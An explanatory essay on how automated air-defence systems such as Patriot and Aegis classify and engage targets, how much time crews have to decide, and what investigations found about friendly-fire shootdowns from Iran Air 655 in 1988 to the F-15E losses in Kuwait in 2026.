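# Autonomous air-defence systems and the opacity of machine decisions in war

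## What does an air-defence system decide by itself?

An air-defence system finds aircraft, missiles and drones in flight and can shoot them down. Nearly all such systems have radars that detect and track objects, a command module whose computers process the radar data, and launchers or guns. Armies place them around cities, airfields and troops, and navies mount them on warships. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of how much control crews keep over these weapons, cites an estimate that 89 states operate them.

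Militaries automated air defence gradually, mostly for speed. A naval gunner in the Second World War followed an attacking aircraft through a gunsight that corrected his aim for the target's motion, and he decided when to shoot. Supersonic aircraft and guided missiles left much less time to aim and decide. In 1967 Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with low-flying missiles, and the United States later developed Phalanx, a radar-directed ship's gun that can find, follow and fire at a target without human help. It entered service around 1980.

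Diplomats and lawyers now debate autonomous weapon systems, which can select and engage targets without further human action once someone has activated them. By that definition, much of air defence has been capable of autonomy for more than forty years. But what the software can do, what a crew has set it to do on a given day and what the crew's orders allow may all differ, and outsiders can usually learn only what the software can do. The systems are also opaque to their crews, who receive an assessment of an object but often cannot find out how the software produced it.

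### One track, from first echo to intercept

Patriot, the U.S. Army's ground-based system against aircraft and missiles, is the best example because the Army has published manuals for it and a psychologist who worked on it for decades has written about it frankly. The U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987) describes a firing battery as one radar, up to eight launchers, a power plant, radio masts and an engagement control station, a shelter on the back of a truck. During an air battle, only the shelter has people in it. An officer and an enlisted operator sit at two consoles, and a third soldier handles communications. The Army has since upgraded the software several times and keeps much of the detail secret, so the published account is a dated outline.

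People make several decisions before anything appears on a screen. The crew points the radar at one sector of the sky, because the antenna does not rotate. The battalion's crew enters the assets to defend, volumes of airspace and identification codes. Someone also chooses the operating mode, following the unit's standing procedures.

The weapon control computer steers the radar beam electronically. When an object enters the sector, the radar receives a series of echoes, which the software joins into a track, a running record of the object's position, speed, height and course. The crew's only part in this is switching on the transmitter beforehand.

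The next step is to classify the track as a type of object, such as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile (which homes in on radar emissions). Air-defence software does this largely from the object's path and speed, and nobody at the console has seen the object itself. The crew can still question the result. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory who had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, reports that the Army now teaches trainees how to query the system about its classifications.

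Next comes identification, in which the system tries to determine whose object it is. The main electronic aid is IFF (identification friend or foe). The radar unit sends a coded radio query, and the transponder on a friendly aircraft should return the right answer. A correct reply is good evidence of a friend, but a missing reply proves very little, because a transponder can fail or hold an out-of-date code, a pilot may have switched it off, and a civilian airliner does not carry the military codes. For this reason the software also uses geography. Bode and Watts describe systems that compare each track with approved engagement zones, which planners draw up from the known flight paths of civilian and friendly military aircraft. If a friendly aircraft's transponder fails and the aircraft strays from its expected path, it can produce much the same data as an intruder.

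Patriot's software gives each track one of six labels: friend, true friend, assumed friend, special friend, unknown or hostile. Several of these leave room for doubt, but the final decision is either to fire or not to fire. The crew can assign the labels by hand or let the software do it, and a separate setting governs firing. So a battery can require a human to approve every shot while letting the software decide which tracks count as hostile.

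Once the tracks have been identified, the software ranks the threats. According to the U.S. Army's *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations*, a 1997 field manual, the software evaluates all the track data to determine which targets are hostile and threatening and in what order to engage them, and shows operators the result. It also picks the launcher, sends it instructions for the missile's first turn, and then fires or waits, depending on the mode.

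After the launch command, the launcher runs an automatic countdown and loads guidance data into the missile's memory. The radar picks up the missile in flight, and the computer steers it towards the target. Near the end, the system uses a method called track-via-missile. The radar illuminates the target with a special signal, and the missile receives the reflection and transmits its aiming error to the ground, where the computer works out a correction and sends it back. This repeats until a proximity fuse sets off the warhead. Patriot's newer PAC-3 missile instead carries its own seeker and destroys the target by hitting it. The crew does not steer the missile, but an operator can abort it in flight, which is the last chance to correct a mistake.

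### Permission to fire

A hostile label from the software does not by itself permit the crew to shoot at a track. Rules of engagement are orders that set out when a unit may use force and within what limits. Commanders revise them as a conflict changes and publish little about them. Engagement authority is the right to order a particular engagement, which the chain of command can grant to a battery or keep at a higher level.

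Patriot can be allowed to decide much less by itself than it is technically able to. The batteries belong to the Army but fight under the Air Force's operational control. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, after Patriot units had shot down two friendly aircraft, the Air Force withdrew the units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. In 2017, according to Hawley, the Air Force still held the authority for every Patriot shot. He points out that a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone could get permission to fire at it.

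### Two modes and a borrowed logic

In semi-automatic mode, the software does everything up to the launch, but a human must give the command to fire. In automatic mode, it fires unless a human stops it. The crew's role in this mode is called supervisory control, or being "on the loop". They watch the system and step in when something looks wrong.

Semi-automatic and automatic modes can use the same radar and threat ranking, but they differ in what happens when the crew does nothing. If the crew is distracted or doubtful, a semi-automatic battery lets the target through, which may kill the people it was defending, while an automatic one fires, perhaps at a friendly aircraft. Which default is better depends on what else is in the sky.

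In the late 1970s and early 1980s, Hawley worked on studies of the system as the Army developed it. Semi-automatic mode seemed to him a modest step beyond Hawk, the missile system that preceded it. Automatic mode was so different that he asked one of the prime contractor's engineers where its logic had come from. The engineer said they had adapted it from Safeguard, the first operational American anti-ballistic-missile system, which was deployed briefly in the 1970s. This account rests on Hawley's memory of the conversation, not on a design document, but it fits the way the mode behaves.

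Safeguard was designed to intercept a nuclear salvo at the edge of space. Once authorised, its computers fought the battle largely alone. That was reasonable, because few objects at that altitude were likely to be friendly and missing a warhead would have been disastrous. Patriot works lower down, among airliners, allied aircraft and clutter, where it is much more likely to misclassify or misidentify an object. Hawley and his colleagues found its engagement rules "brittle" in that setting, meaning they handled unusual or ambiguous cases unreliably. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance was to leave automatic mode off. The designers had included the mode because it was available from Safeguard and might prove useful in some Cold War emergency.

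From 1988 the Army upgraded Patriot to engage short-range ballistic missiles. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic mode to fire at Iraqi Scuds because the engagement was too fast and too complex for a human to take part in each step. After the war, the Army was confident in automatic mode and kept relying on it.

Hawley's main objection to the design is that automatic mode is close to all-or-none. It has few "decision leverage points", his term for places where an operator can influence the engagement logic during an engagement. Operators can override an engagement, abort a missile or return to semi-automatic mode. In Iraq in 2003, commanders improvised another control by putting launchers on standby, so that a battery could stay in automatic mode without firing until someone returned a launcher to ready. These controls stop or release a shot, but they don't let an operator make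 the software give less weight to a particular piece of evidence that is currently unreliable.

Researchers disagree even about the boundary between the modes. Hawley treats semi-automatic Patriot as a system with the operator "in the loop". Bode and Watts use a five-step scale, taken from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, that runs from a human deliberating about each target to a machine attacking with no human involvement. On that scale, an operator who chooses from a list of suggested targets is in the loop, while one who approves a target the program has already selected is on the loop. Bode and Watts draw the line there because approval becomes a brief veto when time is short. Whether they are right about a given engagement depends largely on how many seconds the crew has.

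### How many seconds

The numbers that follow are illustrative and describe no actual weapon. A missile flying at 300 metres per second appears on radar 25 kilometres from where it will hit. It will arrive in 25,000 ÷ 300, or about 83 seconds.

The crew does not get all of them. Suppose the defenders want to destroy the missile no closer than 5 kilometres away. It reaches that point after 67 seconds. An interceptor averaging 1,000 metres per second needs 5 seconds to get there, so it has to leave by second 62. Allow 5 seconds for track formation and 10 for classification, the IFF query and the other checks, and 47 seconds are left for a human decision. In general the crew's share is

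(R − r) / v − r / u − t

where R is the range at first detection, r the range of the intercept, v the speed of the incoming missile, u the average speed of the interceptor and t the time for track formation and checks.

| Illustrative case | Detection to impact | Latest launch | Left for the crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s, one shot | 83 s | 62 s | 47 s |
| 300 m/s, with time for a second shot | 83 s | 49 s | 34 s |
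| 900 m/s, one shot | 28 s | 17 s | 2 s |

The middle row includes 5 seconds to see whether the first interceptor hit. Tripling the missile's speed removes almost all of the crew's time, because the fixed delays stay the same. Asking a higher headquarters for permission would also use up some of the crew's time.

Forty-seven seconds is enough time for a person to look at one track on the screen, ask a question over the radio and reconsider. If twelve such missiles appear together, a crew that takes them one by one has under four seconds for each, and a false or harmless track takes as much attention as a real one. The crew runs short of time rather than launchers. In 1987 a full Patriot battalion had 192 missiles ready to fire, or 32 for each two-console shelter.

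Large salvos therefore push commanders towards automatic mode even when they distrust it. Hawley, who thinks the Army relied on the mode imprudently, accepts that a mass attack by ballistic missiles clearly requires a high level of automation. He adds that a crew can also err by supervising the system too closely and giving it too little latitude. But a commander cannot count on the sky being empty of friendly aircraft when a salvo arrives, and the Safeguard logic fits worst in mixed airspace.

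### Other systems, and a catalogue of 28

Patriot is one of several air-defence systems with an automatic mode. Aegis, the U.S. Navy's shipboard combat system, can run automatically in certain circumstances, according to Bode and Watts. Phalanx is a last line of defence, so it has less time to respond than Patriot or Aegis. The British Ministry of Defence has described Phalanx's automatic mode as a way to destroy incoming rockets within "very limited parameters". But in 2014 Lord Astor of Hever, answering a parliamentary question for the ministry, wrote that a human has to authorise weapons release even with Phalanx. The two statements are consistent if "authorise" can mean switching the mode on, or if British crews do not use the mode. The wording does not make clear which explanation is right, and official assurances about human control are often ambiguous in this way.

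Israel's Iron Dome is often cited alongside Phalanx as a harmless case. In 2020 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that seeks a treaty on autonomous weapons, judged that both seemed to stay within meaningful human control because they work within tight limits in fairly controlled surroundings, target munitions rather than people and allow an override. Bode and Watts disagree, mainly because the override leaves so little time for deliberation. The point about munitions has some force for a system that fires at rockets, but less for Patriot, whose targets include crewed aircraft.

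Bode and Watts catalogued 28 air-defence systems that at least sixty states have operated. The catalogue covers eleven close-in weapons such as Phalanx, eleven area-defence systems, among them Patriot, Iron Dome and the Russian S-400, and six systems against ballistic missiles. Each entry records the system's history, upgrades, targets and automated functions. Where they could find the data, Bode and Watts also recorded the time from detecting a target to engaging it in automatic mode and the number of targets the system can handle at once, as rough indicators of how much room a human has to intervene.

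Five of the close-in systems (Crotale, Kashtan-M, Goalkeeper, Rapier and Pantsir-S1) reportedly respond in about six seconds. The S-400 reportedly takes nine to ten seconds and can engage up to 36 targets simultaneously. People involved in designing India's ballistic-missile defence have described it as so automated that a human may be needed only to abort. Across the catalogue, Bode and Watts find that states handed tasks to the machines gradually through successive upgrades, leaving operators with a role that is minimal but very hard to perform.

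Bode and Watts compiled their catalogue from public sources: makers' brochures, ministry press releases, think-tank reports and news stories. Makers rarely publicise failed tests, and "autonomous" sometimes means only that a battery can work apart from the wider network. Bode and Watts acknowledge these limits and call their entries indicative. A six-second response time describes the machine at its fastest, and how often a crew runs it that way depends on rules of engagement that outsiders cannot read. The catalogue is therefore decent evidence that the capability is widespread. Their stronger conclusion, that human control has in some situations become meaningless, needs evidence of how crews act, and for that they turn to case studies of shootdowns.

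### Where machine learning has entered

None of the steps described so far requires machine learning. In a rule-based system, engineers write down conditions, such as a speed range or an engagement zone, and the software applies them. A machine-learning system derives its conditions from examples, such as many labelled pictures of drones, and nobody writes them out. Machine learning has come into air defence mainly with the drone war in Ukraine.

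Military Times' *Dutch firm uses AI to help drone systems ‘talk’ on Ukraine’s battlefield* (2026) describes a test in the Netherlands in late September 2026, in which the Amsterdam company Intelic flew a mock enemy target at a disused airbase by the North Sea. The company's Nexus software combined radars, cameras and other sensors from several makers and identified the object as an attack. A reconnaissance drone then used image recognition to check that it was an enemy drone. A human made the final decision to launch, and an AI-guided interceptor drone flew out and met the target.

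The picture check adds evidence that Patriot's sequence lacks, because a camera image does not depend on the object's path or speed. Intelic's founder, Maurits Korthals Altes, said that most such systems put the AI in the drone because a pilot is unlikely to hit another drone by hand at high speed. A human therefore decides whether to launch, and onboard software guides the final approach. He also described decision-support software for commanders, who may have a few seconds to decide about a jet-propelled drone.

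Korthals Altes, speaking for the maker, claimed that the whole process could be fully autonomous. The test showed one arrangement of sensors and software working against a mock target, with a person approving the launch. It tells us little about how often the image recognition would mistake a friendly drone for an enemy one in bad weather. Ten months earlier the company had been more modest. IO+'s *Intelic AI rewrites rules of drone warfare with unified command* (2025) presents Nexus as low-level automation with predictable behaviour, and in it Intelic's Miel van den Brekel explained that one builds trust first and extends the capabilities afterwards. The two accounts are compatible, and together they suggest that the product is moving towards greater autonomy.

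Autonomous air-defence systems are promoted for their speed, but not all of that speed comes from taking decisions away from people. Military Times reported that Ukrainian units still sometimes pass operational decisions by chat app or telephone, and that replacing this traffic with autonomous systems saves minutes between detecting a drone and trying to shoot it down. A commander takes far less time than that to approve or refuse a launch, so a force could get much of the gain by linking its sensors and screens while leaving the launch decision with the commander.

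Ukrainian officials also speak of AI that makes recommendations to humans, at least for now. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the defence ministry's AI centre, said the aim is a single system that recommends battlefield decisions from the front-line unit up to strategic command (Hunder, 2026, *Ukraine’s defense AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare*). Ukraine already uses AI to analyse data on Russian missile attacks. But Tsvok was talking about warfare in general, and his remarks do not settle who or what should release an interceptor.

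It is harder to tell whether the older, larger systems use machine learning. According to published descriptions, Patriot runs on programmed engagement rules, and Bode and Watts write that air-defence systems generally rank targets by pre-programmed parameters. Newer software versions may contain learned components that no one has announced. The term "AI" is little help in identifying them. In 2019 Vice Admiral Jon Hill, then director of the U.S. Missile Defense Agency, said that artificial intelligence had been present in many American weapons 15 to 20 years earlier, which makes sense only if the term includes rules that engineers wrote by hand. Bode and Watts likewise cite an upgrade of the Goalkeeper gun as a sign that AI is keeping old systems current, but the report they rely on attributes the improvement partly to "new algorithms", which could mean a trained model or better conventional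 calculations.

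## What has gone wrong in combat?

Most of what outsiders know about these systems in war comes from accidents, because a military that shoots down the wrong aircraft has to investigate and sometimes publishes its findings. Militaries don't publish reports on batteries that correctly held their fire, so accident reports are a poor guide to how often crews and software make the right decision.

The invasion of Iraq in 2003 is a partial exception. Patriot was there to stop ballistic missiles and had no assigned role against aircraft, although batteries could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas Patriot was defending. Patriot batteries engaged all nine, and the board judged that eight engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did. American batteries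 also shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a U.S. Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. In a third incident, a U.S. aircraft fired on a Patriot battery, mistaking it for an enemy missile site.

So two of the 11 engagements by American units hit friends, or 18 per cent, the figure Hawley gives in Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011). That sounds like dreadful software. But coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same month, and two losses in 41,000 is about one in 20,000. Suppose F friendly flights cross the defended sky and the battery wrongly fires at a fraction p of them, while M enemy missiles arrive and it fires at every one. The share of engagements aimed at friends is then

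Fp / (Fp + M)

With F = 41,000, M = 9 and p = 1/20,500, this gives 2/11, or about 18 per cent. If 900 missiles had arrived, with the same F and the same software, the share would have been 2/902, or about 0.2 per cent. Patriot inherited its automatic logic from a system designed for a war with many more incoming missiles.

This calculation is rough, since many of those flights never came near a battery and others passed several. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot units had millions of possible sightings of friendly aircraft, so even a very rare failure was likely to happen at least once.

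### The Tornado, 22 March 2003

At 2.48 a.m. on 23 March in Kuwait (22 March GMT), a Patriot missile hit an RAF Tornado at just under 18,000 feet, killing the pilot and navigator instantly. The Tornado was the second of a pair and was descending towards Ali Al Salem air base after a mission over Iraq. An RAF board of inquiry reconstructed the event from the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage and statements by British and American witnesses. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings.

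The Patriot crew had been watching for ballistic missiles. Their radar picked up a descending object that did not answer the IFF query. The software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, and the crew saw the symbol for one coming directly towards them. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, which their rules of engagement allowed.

The software was working as programmed when it misclassified the jet. Engineers had based its criteria on the many different anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, which made them so broad that a friendly aircraft starting its descent into that airfield fitted them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have.

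The software also counted the missing IFF reply as one of the signs of a hostile missile. A crew that sees the missile symbol and then finds no IFF reply may therefore mistake the missing reply for separate confirmation. The British summary does not describe how the crew weighed the two, but the IFF check gave them much less independent support than it might have seemed to.

The crew had few other ways to check the track. Waiting would probably have worked, because the software would have reclassified the track as the Tornado's flight path changed. But waiting could have killed them if the track had been a real anti-radiation missile, and they had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They also could not easily consult anyone with a wider view, because their communications equipment was still in transit from the United States and they could reach battalion headquarters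 only through a radio relay with a nearby battery. The board thought a better picture of the airspace would have made them more likely to recognise the track as a friendly aircraft whose IFF was not working.

IFF failed on both the battery and the aircraft. The coalition used an encrypted query, Mode 4, and a simpler unencrypted one, Mode 1. The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes, possibly because of the same poor communications. Ground crew had tested the Tornado's Mode 4 before engine start and found it working, and the navigator checked the switches at the right times. Yet the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission. The most likely cause was a power-supply failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. There was a procedure for aircraft with a broken IFF, but crews could follow it only if they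 knew about the fault.

The American and British authorities explained the misidentification differently. U.S. Central Command, which ran the war, attributed it to the failed transponder. It found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" under existing procedures and without negligence, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The RAF board also accepted that the crew had complied with the rules of engagement. But it named eight contributory factors, including the transponder, the rules of engagement, the classification criteria, and flight routes that planners had drawn up without allowing for the positions of Patriot batteries.

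The British list is more convincing. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly in Iraq generally and that the same weakness had appeared in many training exercises. The board said it was puzzled that nobody had mustered the resolve to fix it. If friendly aircraft often failed to answer in exercises, the planners had good reason to expect that some would fail to answer in the war. They could have foreseen the risk of a design that treated silence as a sign of an enemy missile.

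It is unclear whether the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado approved a recommendation or failed to stop an automatic launch. The Ministry of Defence writes that the crew "launched the missile" and could have delayed firing, which suggests a human decision. But the Defense Science Board describes Patriot's operating protocol in the war as largely automatic, and Hawley traces both shootdowns to the Army's decision to rely on automatic mode. If a soldier did give the command, semi-automatic operation did not save the Tornado.

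### Why the launchers went to standby

After the loss of the Tornado, the threat of more ballistic missiles still called for automatic mode, but a battery in that mode might also fire at the next friendly aircraft it misclassified. Putting the launchers on standby seemed to solve this problem. According to Hawley, commanders apparently wanted a "second look" before the system could engage.

Bringing a launcher to ready would normally only prepare it to fire. With the battery in automatic mode and a hostile track already on the screen, this step also triggered the launch, so a single command both readied the launcher and gave consent to fire.

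Hawley's two published accounts differ on when Patriot units began keeping their launchers on standby. In Armed Forces Journal he wrote that this became standard in some units after the "fratricides", in the plural. In the 2017 account he places the decision after the Tornado was shot down and before the F/A-18 was. Both accounts may be true if a few units began the practice in March and others copied it later. The order matters because his explanation of the second shootdown works only if the launchers were already on standby.

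### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003

A Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White on 2 April as he flew his F/A-18C back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. Hawley gives the fullest public account of how it happened. Electromagnetic interference between radars produced a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, with their launchers on standby. The tactical director, who oversaw the batteries' engagements from the battalion's command post, ordered them to "Bring your launchers to ready."

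He wanted the batteries to prepare, according to Hawley, and either did not know that they were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. As soon as the launchers came up, the first available one fired a PAC-3 interceptor. There was no ballistic missile to find, and its seeker locked on to White's aircraft, which happened to be in the area. Hawley doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged an F/A-18.

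In this account, the director had a false track on his display and did not fully understand what his order would do. He could have asked the batteries which mode they were in, or whether other sensors had also detected a missile. Hawley gives no timeline, so it is hard to judge whether he had time to ask either question.

Other accounts describe a different error. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports Central Command's finding that two Patriot batteries had misidentified White's aircraft as an incoming Iraqi missile. Hawley himself wrote in 2011 that the system had misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. If the radar was tracking the jet and the software mislabelled it, tighter criteria or a good IFF reply might have saved White. If interference created a track where there was no object, checking the jet's identity would not necessarily have exposed the mistake.

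Hawley's later version is probably the better guide. It is more specific, and his team at the Army Research Laboratory had spent months in 2004 reading documents and interviewing people about both incidents. But outsiders cannot confirm it, because Central Command gave no reason for the misidentification in its public summary and the Defense Science Board's full report is classified. In the public version of its report, the board warned that there was often too little data to determine the exact causes of the failures.

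The soldiers' share of the blame is also in dispute. Central Command found that they had violated standard launch procedures but did not publish which ones. An Army board of inquiry recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director because it judged that enough evidence was available after the launch for him to terminate the engagement. Hawley considers that judgement an obvious case of hindsight bias. He argues that the crews in both incidents did what the Army had trained them to do, and that the Army overestimated its system's reliability. His argument explains the crews' behaviour well, but it does not rule out a breach of procedure. It is impossible to say how much the breach mattered without knowing which rule they broke.

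Ten months after White's death, while the Army was still praising the upgraded Patriot's performance, Riggs (2004) asked in *Blue On Blue*, on a Texas television station, whether chronic problems with the system had contributed. The official findings came out in December 2004, more than 20 months after the death. Ricks (2004), in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, reported that General John Abizaid, the head of Central Command, had asked for a review of the findings. A spokeswoman said she did not know what the review had concluded.

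The investigators also ranked the general causes differently. The Defense Science Board listed poor IFF first, then the weak links between Patriot and other sensors, then an operating philosophy that suited heavy missile attacks but not a sky full of friendly aircraft. Hawley puts the reliance on automation first and says little about IFF. The ranking depends partly on which shootdown one considers. A working transponder would have saved the Tornado, as the RAF board found, but might not have helped White if the track was false. The Defense Science Board and Hawley agree that one remedy is to give operators more control over engagements.

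The Army later added a control called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly before the battery engages a track. Hawley writes in Armed Forces Journal that it had the same effect as putting launchers on standby, without the drawback. With a separate command for consent, a crew could keep its launchers ready without also authorising a shot.

### Iran Air 655, 3 July 1988

Fifteen years before the Patriot losses, an American crew killed far more people with a system whose data were largely right. The cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Airbus airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that civil and military aircraft shared. The ship fired two missiles at the airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Navy's investigation, which could draw on recorded data from the ship's Aegis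 combat system.

Those data showed an aircraft climbing steadily, at an airliner's speed, with its transponder sending a civilian code. Several of the crew believed the aircraft was an Iranian F-14 fighter, and in the last minutes they told the captain that it was descending towards the ship. Neither conclusion came from Aegis. The captain had less than four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. The ship broadcast warnings on distress frequencies, but the airliner's crew did not respond and may not have realised that the calls were meant for them.

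The crew's belief that the airliner was an F-14 seems to have started with an IFF reading. One operator reported a military code. The investigators thought he had probably left his equipment pointing at the airfield as the airliner flew away, and so picked up a military aircraft on the ground. Once the crew expected an attack, they fitted later information to that expectation. Fogarty's team attributed the error to stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of the data.

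The crew could have read the altitude from a console and compared it with an earlier reading. This was harder than it should have been, because the large displays in front of the captain did not show altitude, and operators had to work out for themselves whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. A later explanation is that someone asked about the airliner by its old track number. Aegis had merged the airliner's track with one held by another ship and changed its number, and the old number went to an American aircraft that was descending. The answer could therefore have been correct for that aircraft but not for the airliner. This has never been confirmed, but it would explain a report that is otherwise hard to account for.

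The investigators came from the US Navy, the service that had fired, and Iran did not accept the American account. But the recording contradicted the Navy's own crew, which makes it more credible than if it had supported them. The captain of USS Sides, a nearby frigate that was also tracking the aircraft, judged that it was not a threat.

### Ukraine International Airlines PS752, 8 January 2020

A few hours after Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, an Iranian air-defence unit near Tehran shot down a Ukrainian Boeing 737 that had just left the city's main airport, killing all 176 people on board. The unit was on alert for American retaliation and was using a Tor, a Russian-made short-range missile system carried on a single vehicle.

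Iran's civil aviation investigators traced the mistake to the unit's alignment. After moving the vehicle, the crew had not reset its reference to north, which left an error of more than 100 degrees. The radar could measure the airliner's position relative to the vehicle quite accurately and still display it in the wrong part of the sky. A plane flying away from the airport appeared to be approaching Tehran from the south-west, and the operator took it for a cruise missile.

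The operator tried to reach his command centre but did not get through. He fired without the approval that procedure required, then launched a second missile about half a minute later. An Iranian general said the operator had had ten seconds to decide. Iran had left its civil airspace open. The 737's transponder was working and the airport's controllers knew where the aircraft was, but that information did not reach the operator.

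Iran at first denied having shot the aircraft down, and its later explanation depends on evidence that only Iran held. A Canadian government forensic team found no sign that anyone had planned the attack and accepted that the operator had probably misidentified the airliner. But the team criticised Iran for leaving much of its account unsupported, including how the misalignment came about. The misalignment explanation is plausible and fits the outcome, but it is also convenient for the state because it puts most of the fault on one crew.

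### USS Gettysburg, 21–22 December 2024

The most recent case with a published investigation also involves Aegis, on USS Gettysburg, a cruiser of the same class as the Vincennes. The Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts in the Red Sea. On the evening of the incident, the carrier's aircraft had struck Houthi targets in Yemen, and the Houthis had responded sooner than expected with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles.

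At 11.25 p.m. Greenwich time on 21 December (22 December in the Red Sea), the cruiser fired a missile at an F/A-18F returning to the carrier, which the crew had mistaken for a cruise missile. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) recounts the events as given in the Navy's investigation. The jet's two airmen watched the launch and thought the ship was aiming at a drone until the missile turned towards them. They ejected and survived. A second missile, fired within about a minute, passed one or two plane-lengths behind another Super Hornet. The ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire.

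The cruiser's crew had poor information about the aircraft around them that night. The two aircraft appeared as "unknown" instead of "friendly", and people on board believed all the friendly aircraft had already landed. Link 16, the data network over which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the ship had reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, restoring it only shortly before the engagements, and that the radar aircraft overhead was also having trouble.

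The ship's IFF equipment had been failing intermittently for weeks. It sometimes showed old returns, left out replies in the newest encrypted mode, or failed to match replies to the tracks they belonged to. The watchstanders on duty did not know it was not working. A person who trusts the equipment will assume that an aircraft with no reply on the display did not send one, when the ship's equipment may have failed to show it.

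Others in the strike group had better information. At 11.25 the group's military lawyer noticed friendly tracks where the supposed cruise missile had been, and someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." But the battle watch captain gave no order to cease or hold fire for almost five minutes, according to Air Force Times. An immediate order might still have come too late for the first aircraft, but the delay shows how badly the crews had lost track of what was happening.

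The investigators held the cruiser's commanding officer responsible. They found his decision to shoot "neither responsible nor prudent" given all the information available to him, but added that people at several levels could have prevented it. The Navy relieved him of command in January 2025. The cruiser had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days, and its crew had not taken part in planning the strikes.

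The Navy's short public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), leaves out the equipment problems. It attributes the misidentification to too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and poor cohesion across the group. Yet a senior officer told reporters at the release that the IFF software fault had affected Aegis ships generally, and another put spending on Aegis deficiencies since the incident at over $55 million. In 2004 the short American account of the Tornado had similarly reduced a long list of causes to a faulty transponder. In both cases the longer investigation found technical and human failures.

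Both press accounts refer to the commanding officer's decision to engage, and neither describes an automatic launch, so the ship seems to have fired on his order. It is less clear whether Aegis suggested the cruise-missile label or the crew supplied it. The answer would significantly affect what the case shows about the software, but the Navy redacted many of the conclusions.

### Three F-15Es over Kuwait, March 2026

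On 2 March 2026, friendly fire destroyed three American F-15E fighters in Kuwait while Iran was attacking the country with aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected and survived. U.S. Central Command first said that Kuwaiti air defences had shot the fighters down by mistake, in a statement quoted in JNS's *Kuwait shot US pilots down in 'apparent friendly fire,' American military says* (2026). Many people took this to mean surface-to-air missiles, and the incident looked like a repeat of the Patriot losses of 2003.

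Within days, the Wall Street Journal's sources gave a different account. According to The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026), they said a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had fired three missiles at the American jets. Central Command declined to say whether Kuwaiti aircraft were involved. The two accounts do not strictly conflict, since "air defences" can include fighters.

As far as recent reporting shows, no investigation has publicly settled the matter. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reported on 24 September that Congressional Research Service figures listed the three aircraft as friendly-fire losses, but that public information had still not fully explained the misidentification. It also cited experts who studied images of the event and concluded that an F/A-18's missile had hit at least one of the jets. On balance, the evidence points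 to the F/A-18's pilot.

If that is right, a trained pilot flying an American-made fighter made the same kind of mistake three times in one engagement, and no automated battery was responsible. That makes these losses a useful comparison for the others. Fratricide was common long before anyone automated air defence, and a force that removed the software would still shoot down some of its own aircraft.

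### Sorting the causes

| Incident | Machine error | Misread display | Broken procedure | Missing information | Evidence about opacity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Wrong classification, from criteria that were too broad | None found | None by the crew, but the rules were weak | IFF reply, Mode 1 codes, wider air picture | Some |
| F/A-18, 2003 | False track, on Hawley's account | No, but the director misjudged the effect of his order | Yes, details unpublished | Whether a missile existed; which mode was in use | The strongest |
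| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Little | Yes | IFF equipment probably left on the wrong spot | Contact with the airliner | Very little |
| PS752, 2020 | Wrong bearing, after the crew's alignment error | None reported | Yes | Contact with command; civil traffic data | Very little |
| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | IFF and data-link faults | Not established | Yes | That the IFF was failing; that friends were still airborne | Some |
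| F-15Es, 2026 | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | None so far |

A case supports a claim about opacity if the people in charge would probably have acted differently had they been able to see how the system reached its output. The second Patriot shootdown best meets this test. The tactical director could not see that the missile track came from interference, and he did not realise what the software would do when the launchers became ready. This last problem differs from an unexplained classification because he needed to know what the system was about to do, and a plain warning that the next command would release a missile might have been enough.

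The Tornado case is weaker evidence than people often suppose. The crew saw a missile symbol and could not readily see how broad the category behind it was. If the screen had shown that the match rested on a generic flight profile and a missing transponder reply, they might have waited. But people could understand the criteria. Engineers had written them down, and somebody could have tightened them or explained them to the crews before the war. A working transponder would also have saved the aircraft without making the software any less opaque.

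The watchstanders on the Gettysburg could not see that one of Aegis's inputs had failed. An explanation of how Aegis combined its evidence would not have helped them if the system had treated the missing reply as genuine. They needed a fault warning, as did the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

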